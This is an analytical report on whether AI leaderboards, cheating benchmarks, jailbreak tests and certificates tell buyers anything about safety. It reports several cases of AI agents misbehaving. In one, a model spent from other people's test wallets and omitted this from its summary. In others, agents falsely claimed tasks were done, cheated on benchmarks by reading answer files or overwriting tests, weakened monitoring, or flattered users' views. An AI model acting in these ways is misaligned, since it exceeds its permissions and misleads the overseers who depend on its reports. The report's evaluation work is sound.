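The defence fails when a pass leads buyers to drop other precautions that would have done more good. Suppose 10 of every 100 agents on the market have a serious fault, each faulty agent would cause one large loss, and an audit catches four of the 10. Suppose also that a buyer can prevent three-quarters of such losses by having staff approve every payment.

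| What the buyer relies on | Expected losses per 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Staff approval only | 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 |
| Audit and staff approval | 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 |
| Audit only | 6 |

The audit is worth having if the buyer keeps the approvals, but if the buyer drops them after seeing the certificate, losses are more than twice what they would have been without the audit. In general, replacing a precaution with an audit increases losses whenever the audit catches a smaller share of faults than the precaution stops.

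No experiment seems to have measured whether buyers do this. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that people who deploy agents tend to take a high benchmark score as a sign that an agent can be deployed, but this observation comes from a review of other work, not from measuring what buyers did. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, lists false confidence among the risks of audits in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. The risk is probably greatest where claims go beyond the evidence, as when the Cloud Security Alliance describes certified agents as demonstrably safe.

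### Five questions on which the positions part

The first question is validity, meaning whether a score or certificate measures safety in the use the buyer has in mind. Arena relies on people's preferences, and certifiers rely on written criteria. The scientific sceptics doubt that either predicts behaviour outside the test.

A result is open to manipulation if a company can improve it without making the product any safer. Advocates of open evaluation expect outsiders to catch this by checking the published data, whereas Brundage and colleagues think an examiner needs access to confidential records.

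An examiner who depends on a developer for money or access may not be impartial. Certifiers say accreditation and professional rules keep them honest, but Scholl expects competition to outweigh such rules.

A buyer also has to check whether the result applies to the version and configuration on offer. A leaderboard can rate a new model within days, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can outlast several models, and an audit of a frontier developer doesn't cover the chatbot that another company builds on its model.

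The last question is who is accountable for a wrong assessment. Arena disclaims all warranties, and certifiers can lose their accreditation, but a buyer who suffers a loss will also want to know who pays for it.

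## Whether scores and certificates measure safety

A measure is valid if it tracks the property someone uses it to infer, so it can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. Arena's votes are good evidence of which answers its visitors like, but they give a buyer very little evidence of whether an agent will delete the wrong files or leak customer records.

### What a voter can see

Arena does not require visitors to check either answer before they vote, so a vote records what appealed to them at that moment. Many harms are not visible in an answer because they affect someone else, emerge weeks later, or come from something an agent did before it replied.

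The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* describes a case from June 2026. OpenAI had asked a research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The model couldn't get the free test currency it needed, so it derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 wallet addresses and spent from one that held enough. It left the spending out of its final summary, and OpenAI discovered it nearly three months later while reviewing old activity. The currency had no market value, so the harm was slight, but a voter comparing that summary with another model's would have had no reason to mark it down. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers worked with AI agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed it had not.

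Voters can't detect some faults even if they read every word of an answer. One is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking models for the same forecast with and without a line about the user's own opinion. Suppose a model gives a new Alzheimer's treatment a 50% chance of approval by 2040, but says 75% to a user who works in neuroscience and is optimistic. It has moved halfway from 50% to 100%, towards that user's view. DeepSeek's model moved about that far, on average, towards both optimists and sceptics. A voter sees only the forecast given to them, so they can't detect the shift, and they may prefer the answer because it agrees with them. The paper cites earlier research that found training models on people's preferences can encourage this behaviour.

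### Three rankings of conduct

Three recent public rankings try to measure conduct directly. Arena's Alignment Index tracks acts such as deleting files without permission, based on about 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for real tasks. Real tasks have an advantage over staged ones because they give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

They also make models harder to compare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on 8,600 transcripts of real coding work. In the public part of the data, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. The post warns against comparing the models, because each had a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that people choose for harder jobs has more chances to go wrong. Arena's index has the same weakness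 if its users give different kinds of work to different models. Assigning the models at random would largely remove this weakness.

The word "alignment" is also broad. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that people use "misalignment" for anything from an accidental false statement to deliberate concealment. Anyone who combines such behaviours into a single score has to decide how many false statements are as bad as one act of concealment, and a buyer might decide differently.

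CheatBench, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses staged tasks instead. Each task sets an expectation of honest work, contains a clue that leads to a shortcut, and defines an act that counts as cheating. In one task, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the reference coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the clue but cheats if it tries to read the file. Depending on the task, either a language model judges the whole record or a classifier judges the logged actions. The overall score is the average of ten categories. Among the nine agents tested, it ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

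IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* calls Opus 5.5 "the most trustworthy" because of this result. But Phan and colleagues say a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. An agent can also score low because it lacks skill. On matched tasks, older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than current ones, but they also found fewer of the clues.

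Some of CheatBench's tasks are impossible to complete honestly. In a jigsaw-counting task, for example, the checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. The benchmark therefore measures what agents do when honest work keeps failing. A buyer would want to know this, but the cheating rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, where an honest attempt often succeeds.

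The scores also depend on what an agent assumes it may do. When Phan and colleagues added the words "Don't cheat!" to the instructions, GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47% to 3%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%. The standard instructions for the arithmetic tasks already prohibited computing with code, but Astra cheated in every episode. With the two extra words, it cheated in 5% of episodes.

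A critic could say that the original scores measure unclear instructions more than dishonesty. Phan and colleagues reply that nobody at work lists every forbidden shortcut, and that an agent should understand an interviewer expects a candidate's own work. Their reply is convincing for a buyer whose staff will give an agent brief, casual instructions, but a buyer who controls the instructions should care more about the scores with the reminder. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that such reminders sometimes work well, but that careless wording can have unintended consequences because models follow instructions so literally.

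Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 75% of episodes, compared with 62% for the rest, which complicates the concern that models behave better when they recognise a test. The difference may be partly because an agent usually has to find the bait before it can suspect a test. In another episode, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file in its next command, so an examiner who read only its stated intention would have passed it.

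Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, the tracker covers 17 benchmarks. One is for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. Another is for prompt injection, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. The tracker also covers excessive token use, which is mainly a matter of cost, so a buyer should look at the benchmarks relevant to the purchase before drawing conclusions from the word "hazard".

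A buyer should also find out who or what labels a run as a failure, because evaluators use different rules. Stein, Brown and colleagues found that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by searching for published solutions or overwriting the tests. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which discusses that earlier study, also counts failed attempts and probing of the test's infrastructure, so a run could count as cheating there but not in theirs. The UK's AI Security Institute defines cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve a task's goal. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

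NIST, the American standards agency, asks readers to treat its figures on cheating as detections by its current tool, not as an absolute claim about any model. People reviewed every case of successful cheating that the software flagged, but the software could have missed others.

### Claude Opus 5.5 on all three

Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly ranked sixth on Arena's index, but it had the best score on CheatBench. On the tracker's reward-hacking benchmark, it was behind GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, three other OpenAI models. The table gives failure rates on the two rankings that measure cheating, so lower is better. A dash means no figure is available.

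| Model | CheatBench, overall | Frontier Hazard Tracker, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 11% | 4.1% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 47% | – |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | – | 0.8% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 75% | 62.8% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 78% | 50.9% |

The three results are compatible. CheatBench tested nine agents and Arena ranked 27 models, so the five models above Opus 5.5 on Arena's index may not have been in CheatBench. The two rankings also measure different behavior, and a model that is scrupulous about answer keys could still be careless with files.

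The apparent reversal between Claude and Astra involves two versions of Astra. OpenAI may have made the later version more honest, or Gray Swan's scenarios may be less likely to prompt dishonesty. The wording of the instructions could also explain the difference, since two extra words lowered GPT-6 Astra's CheatBench score to 3%. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

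The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is also small for a test with 25 scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, a single scenario could account for nearly all of the gap. This would happen if Opus 5.5 failed that scenario every time and GPT-6.2 Astra failed it one time in five, while both behaved perfectly in the other 24. A buyer has no good reason to choose one over the other based on this figure.

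An overall score can also mislead a buyer because it combines categories in which an agent may behave very differently. More than half of Opus 5.5's score on CheatBench comes from mathematical research, where it opened a planted proof in 62% of episodes, and it did not cheat in five of the ten categories. For a buyer who wants a coding agent, the software engineering results are more relevant, and the ranking there is quite different. GPT-6 Sol, with an overall score of 72%, did not cheat on any of those tasks, whereas Muse Spark 1.3, which came second overall with 39%, cheated on half of them. However, each agent had only about 20 coding tasks, so even a score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. At that rate, an agent would still have about a 5% chance of not cheating in 20 tasks (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

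The large gaps are more informative. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 on both rankings, and two organisations designed the tests separately. Gaps that large are unlikely to come from one odd scenario, so a buyer can reasonably give them some weight. Gemini and Grok swap places between the two rankings, so their order means little.

There is some reason to expect different rankings to broadly agree. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that a single general factor explained much of the variation across 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty and resistance to manipulation. A model that behaves well on one test is therefore more likely to behave well on another. But to find out which ranking best predicts failures for customers, someone would have to compare each ranking with how often the same model versions fail in customers'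 use, as OpenAI's researchers did for their own tests.

### What a certificate is evidence of

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has certain procedures and that auditors found people following them. To infer that its products are safer, a buyer has to assume that the procedures improve the company's decisions and that better decisions prevent failures. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, a company can carry out a careful impact assessment before every release and then release the model whatever the assessment finds.

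A certificate for a company's management system doesn't measure how its models behave. Anthropic's certificate covers the system behind all its models, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46% on CheatBench and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11%, so the certificate doesn't help a buyer choose between them. The hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened after it announced its certification in 2025. A certified company can therefore have serious failures, but one company's record can't show whether certification makes them rarer.

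Avani Desai and other certifiers argue for accredited assurance by pointing to the examiners' competence and independence, not to figures showing that certified companies have fewer failures. Such figures could be misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose that careful companies have two serious incidents a year and careless ones have six, whether or not they are certified. If 80% of certified companies and 40% of uncertified ones are careful, the certified companies average 2.8 incidents and the uncertified ones average 4.4, even though certification has prevented none.

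The difference would still be useful to a buyer, who only needs to know which vendors are safer. A government could not use it to judge whether requiring certificates would reduce harm. The difference could also disappear once buyers insist on certification, because careless companies would then have a reason to get certified too.

Incident counts also depend on how well companies monitor for failures. A company with good monitoring finds more of its own failures, as OpenAI did when it reviewed old activity and discovered the wallet incident. If certification improves monitoring, certified companies may report more incidents while causing fewer. A fair comparison would have outsiders run the same tests on products from certified and uncertified companies, rather than rely on company reports. A buyer who hears that certified vendors are safer should ask for evidence of this kind.

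An AIUC-1 certificate is based on tests of behaviour, so it raises the same questions as CheatBench about which acts count as failures and whether the scenarios resemble the buyer's work.

### When nobody finds a failure

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whoever finds it, but a clean result is only as good as the search behind it.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes tests of four models by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. FAR.AI looked for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get a model to answer more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or chemical weapons. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 for a working one, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found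 none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

The failures prove that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had serious weaknesses when FAR.AI tested them. The clean results show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attacks, which combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. An attacker with an unpublished technique might still succeed. FAR.AI says that meeting its minimum standard does not by itself make a model secure.

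A clean result should reassure a buyer more when the search was more likely to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that an agent has a certain serious flaw. If a search would find that flaw 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 47% (0.45/0.95). If the search would find it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5% (0.025/0.525).

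FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest how much an attacker's skill can matter. Random attacks produced 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts, while expert-guided attacks produced 231 in 500. If attempts succeeded independently at those rates, 100 random attacks would have about a 16% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks, compared with about 0.2% for ten expert-guided attacks. A vendor that advertises only the number of attacks its product survived leaves out more important information about who made them and how.

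This is especially hard to judge with a crowd, because an organiser can count the attempts but usually can't tell what share of the possible failures they covered. In 90,000 agent sessions, users may have asked for thousands of websites and hardly ever for a payroll run. A model's clean record in those sessions would then give a buyer little evidence about payroll.

Even a recorded failure needs checking before it counts as proof of a fault. Another evaluator told agents that its chess test measured whether they could beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do through its own play. When Phan and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine in 90% of games. When they changed one sentence to say that the test measured its ability against "other players", the rate fell to 15%. Astra may therefore have had some reason to think that the original instructions allowed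 it to use an engine.

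## Whether companies or chance can move a public ranking

Arena measures how often people prefer a model's answers. Its ranking can mislead even buyers who want to know this if the vendor chose which of several scores to publish, or if a handful of votes decided which model came first.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that a few large companies had an unfair advantage on Arena. They analysed about two million battles (contests between two models' answers) and leaderboard snapshots up to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They disclose that eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and that the study began after they noticed that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Their findings come from observations, experiments and simulations, which deserve different amounts of trust.

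### The 27 private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site and prompted the anonymous models for the name of the company or lab that had trained them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 private variants (unreleased versions whose scores Arena did not publish) on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found none from academic labs.

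These counts are observations, but the link to each company depends on the models' own answers, which can be wrong. The variant "kronus" named Meta in 73 responses, while "unicorn-engine-4" did so in only one. Fourteen other models gave no usable answer. Still, a few mistakes would hardly change the overall finding, and Arena's operators did not dispute the count of 27 when they replied.

Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had many chances to pick a lucky or well-liked version, but they could not see the variants' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by picking. They estimated the possible gain in two other ways.

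*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation that drew scores for model variants at random around an average rating of 1,200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points above that average. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen how widely the variants' scores would spread, which determined the size of the gain. The objection is right about the 50-point figure, which should not be quoted as a measurement of Arena.

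The other was a live experiment in March 2025, in which the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary statistical noise. The experiment matters because a company that can see both scores and publish only the higher one benefits from that noise without improving its model.

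The larger model is a different case because voters may really have preferred one version. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair as long as the developer then sells the version that won and the buyer wants what Arena's voters want.

### How much luck is in the best of 27

Suppose that a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variant's true rating plus a random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of the 27 is on average 2.0 standard errors above zero. Selection alone is therefore expected to raise the published score about two standard errors above the true rating.

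A single score has about a 2.3% chance of being that far too high. With 27 scores, there is about a 46% chance that at least one is that far too high (1 − 0.977^27).

The effect in rating points depends on the number of votes. Under Arena's Bradley–Terry formula, one rating point equals about 0.144 percentage points of the vote when two models are evenly matched. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of a vote share is about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points. The table assumes close contests against opponents whose ratings are already settled.

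| Votes behind each variant's score | Standard error | Expected luck in the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

If a developer tested 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,506, it could expect the best of them to score about 1,528 by chance after 1,000 votes each, Arena's minimum for listing a model. That score would have been just ahead of the leader's on the November text board.

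LMArena's analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is in the same range as the middle row of the table and much less than the simulated 50 points. If the variants are nearly identical, LMArena's estimate is the better one. A company could gain more by testing variants that differ in how much voters like them, but part of that gain would reflect a real difference in voter preference.

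LMArena also points out that the effect of luck shrinks as new people vote. If the chosen variant enters the leaderboard with its 1,000 lucky votes and LMArena pools them with later ones, the expected excess falls from 22 points to about 7 after 2,000 new votes, and to about 2 after 9,000. A model's rank in launch week is therefore less reliable than its rank two months later, but the vendor may still be advertising the earlier one.

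Arena could remove this luck completely by ignoring votes cast before a model's release. It has done something similar at least once. According to the changelog, in July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason there.

### The model that Meta ranked and the one it released

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its conference abstract that a company tested 27 private variants, then made one model public in second place on the leaderboard. The abstract does not name the company, but the variants appeared shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

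Arena ranked a version of Llama 4, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", that Meta had customised for voters, not the version people could download. In the statement that Willison quotes, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected of providers. Arena gave the downloadable version its own entry, released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results so that people could see what voters had been choosing between, and promised to change its rules.

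More votes would not have solved this problem, because they would only have measured more precisely how much people liked a model they could not download. Luck affects a score less as votes accumulate, but the experimental model may well have deserved its score, since voters did like its answers. The released version needed separate votes, and until it had them, a buyer had no Arena score for it.

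### Who gets the voters' data

Testing on Arena also gives developers real prompts, which they can study or use for training. Singh and colleagues used the number of battles each company's models took part in to estimate its share of all the data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. Each prompt goes to two models, so two companies can receive the same one.

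Some companies had more models on the site, and Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small developer. A company that ran its own model received every prompt sent to it, but a developer whose model ran on someone else's service could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving that model.

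LMArena objected that the study put open models at 8.8%, when the official statistics showed 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The study's figure of 8.9% covers only models it classes as fully open-source. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often had several of them. This is a reasonable way to run a website, but it gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

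The researchers tested whether the data helps by training a small language model three times, changing only how much of the training material came from Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with an AI model as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
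|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The model seems to have become better at answering the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without gaining general knowledge.

LMArena correctly objects that no human voted in this experiment, so it does not show a 112% gain on Arena. Models' results on ArenaHard closely match their results on Arena, with a correlation of 98.6%, but two tests that normally agree can diverge once a developer trains for one of them. The experiment still gives a good reason to expect some advantage, particularly because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company with a large sample of one month's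 prompts has therefore already seen some of the next month's, although Arena's prompts are fresher than those of a fixed benchmark.

The study's final criticism concerned retired models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing to visitors. They simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and retired one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed. This shows that retiring models can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking, but it doesn't show that Arena's ranking was distorted this way.

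### Arena's rules on private testing

The researchers called private testing an undisclosed policy. LMArena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. An earlier version of the rules, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, did allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were part of the researchers' experiment.

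It is therefore too strong to call private testing in general "undisclosed". But LMArena promised to say explicitly that a provider could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear. A reader who knew that companies could preview a model would not have guessed that a company might test 27 variants for one published score.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (8 September 2025) made the permission explicit. It also introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release, which stays until the model has collected enough fresh votes. LMArena had said in its reply to the study that it would use such a label only when more than ten models were in private testing at once, and would remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The adopted rule covers more models but does not state a vote threshold.

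By April 2026, Arena had started letting providers list a model shortly before its public release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if they differ. This would have caught a case like Llama 4, but the written confirmation applies only to models listed this way.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules as they stood in late October 2026. A provider can still test several variants of an unreleased model. Arena sends it the results privately and takes the variants off the site, and the provider can withdraw a variant before its test is finished. Once a model is public, Arena will not pause or stop a test of it, and publishes the score at the end. A company can therefore keep a poor score private for a variant it never sells, but not for a model that Arena tests after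 release.

The table compares the five changes that Singh and colleagues asked for with these rules.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no retraction | Scores of unreleased variants stay private |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time per provider | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
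| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every model removed | Public list of models retired from battles |

Arena has been more willing to disclose what happens to public models than to restrict what companies do in private. Leaderboard readers still can't see how many variants a company tested before choosing the one listed. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how much luck raised a new score. Readers can at least take the "preliminary" label as a warning that the number of variants may matter.

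### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also change without any company trying to influence it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested how many votes they would have to remove to change which model came first. They used 57,477 votes released by Arena, from a time when two preview versions of GPT-4 ranked first and second. Removing two votes made the two models swap places.

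The researchers could not try every combination of votes, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the whole ranking. The recalculation confirmed every change they report, but their search may have missed others, so a ranking that did not change in their tests could still be fragile.

Both removed votes were surprising defeats, in which a GPT-4 model lost to a much weaker one. Such votes have a large effect under the Bradley–Terry formula. If a model is expected to beat an opponent nine times in ten, one defeat lowers its rating about nine times as much as one win raises it. In one of the contests, the user asked how to package Python code, and the winning answer was short and broke off before the end. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are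 statistically fragile, new study warns* that such a voter may have clicked on the wrong answer or not been paying attention.

It would be a mistake to read this as evidence of fraud. The researchers searched for the votes that mattered most, whoever had cast them, and in any close contest there will be some. If a candidate wins an election by one vote, taking away two of the winner's votes changes the result, even if everyone voted honestly. The same method changed the top team in a set of 109,892 professional basketball games after the removal of 17 games, and nobody would conclude from this that the games were fixed. (Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk, and other researchers have shown that dishonest votes can change the top of Arena's ranking.)

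Huang and colleagues found that the two leading models were nearly tied. When they left out every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader, and when they left out the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. They also removed a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, in each of 100 trials, and the same model still came first in 77. Random losses of this size therefore usually left the leader in place, but the changes in the other 23 trials show that its lead was small.

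Treating models with overlapping margins of error as tied helped only a little. Removing 29 votes still changed the group of models that shared first place. Margins of error describe what would probably happen with a different random sample of votes, while this test measures how much the result depends on a few particular votes in the existing sample.

One ranking, MT-bench, was much harder to change. Its 58 expert-level judges, mostly graduate students, compared models' answers to 80 carefully written questions. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes (2.74%) before the leader changed. They suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain the difference.

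The use of human experts may be part of the explanation, but MT-bench also included only six models, so close rivals were less likely. When an AI model replaced the human judges on MT-bench, 40 of 2,400 votes were needed, or 1.67%. On the crowdsourced boards, the figure was never above about 0.25%, so the human experts can't be the whole reason. Isolating their effect would require giving experts and a crowd the same answers from the same models.

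Arena's text board now has more than nine million votes, so each vote counts for much less than it did in the study. More votes can establish a small difference more firmly, but they can't create one between two models that people like equally. For a buyer choosing between the top two, price or security test results will usually be a better guide than rank.

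## Whether payment biases the examiner

A pass is informative only if faulty systems are more likely to fail than sound ones. Suppose that 80 of every 100 AI systems on the market are sound, the other 20 have a serious fault, and an examiner passes 95% of the sound ones. A buyer who knows nothing else about a system should be 80% confident that it is sound. How much a pass should raise that confidence depends on how many of the faulty systems also pass.

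| Share of unsound systems that pass | Sound systems passed | Unsound systems passed | Chance that a system with a pass is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| 50% | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| 80% | 76 | 16 | 83% |
| 95% | 76 | 19 | 80% |

In the last row, a pass is worthless even though the examiner fails five applicants in 100. A buyer therefore can't judge an examiner by its failure rate alone, because the examiner may be failing the wrong systems.

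A buyer would often learn more from a published failure than from a pass. Even the examiner who passes 80% of unsound systems fails four of the 20, along with four sound ones, so a failure lowers the buyer's confidence that a system is sound from 80% to 50%. But vendors have no reason to advertise a failure, so buyers mostly see the passes.

A vendor needs a lenient examiner mainly when its product is faulty. If payment influences examiners, it is therefore likely to raise the figures in the first column of the table, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety.

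### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence on payment comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay.

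The rules already contained several safeguards. The regulator certified the audit teams and reviewed them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

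The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers changed the system for about half of them. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the rechecks.

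In the unreformed group, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the rechecks were over the limit. Auditors also put 73% of their particulate readings in the narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the rechecks fell.

The reforms cut false passes by about 80%. Readers can also use the published figures to calculate how reliable a pass was in each group.

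| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings within the limit, according to rechecks** | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| **Readings within the limit, according to auditors** | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| **Share of passes that were true, at most** | 66% | 92% |

The last row gives upper bounds because it assumes that auditors passed every reading that really was within the limit. In the unreformed group, a pass therefore raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from 56% to at most 66%.

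Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also responded to the reform by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the unreformed group, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly.

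The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who must be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks the work, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

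An AI vendor also chooses and pays the examiner for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, so the basic arrangement is the same as in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues list audits against ISO 14001, ISO's standard for environmental management, among those with this conflict of interest. Their results also give reason not to rely on licensing alone, because the auditors in Gujarat already had licences they could lose.

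The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI audits. A large certifier or accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small firm that sells audits for $480. Rechecking is also harder in AI, because two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company's risk assessment was adequate, while two engineers who measure the same chimney within a fortnight can expect similar readings. Technical tests of a model are closer to chimney readings, and a second laboratory could repeat a random sample of them if it had access to the same version.

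### TRUSTe's seals

Payment may also affect who applies for a certificate. TRUSTe was a nonprofit that sold privacy seals to websites, and eWEEK pointed out that its income came from the companies it certified. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor to compare TRUSTe-certified sites with other popular sites. By those ratings, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

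In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman attributes this to which sites wanted the seal. A site that customers already trust gains little from a seal, while a doubtful site gains a lot, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep the doubtful ones out. He contrasts TRUSTe with a competing scheme, BBBOnline, so he is criticizing lax certification rather than certification in general.

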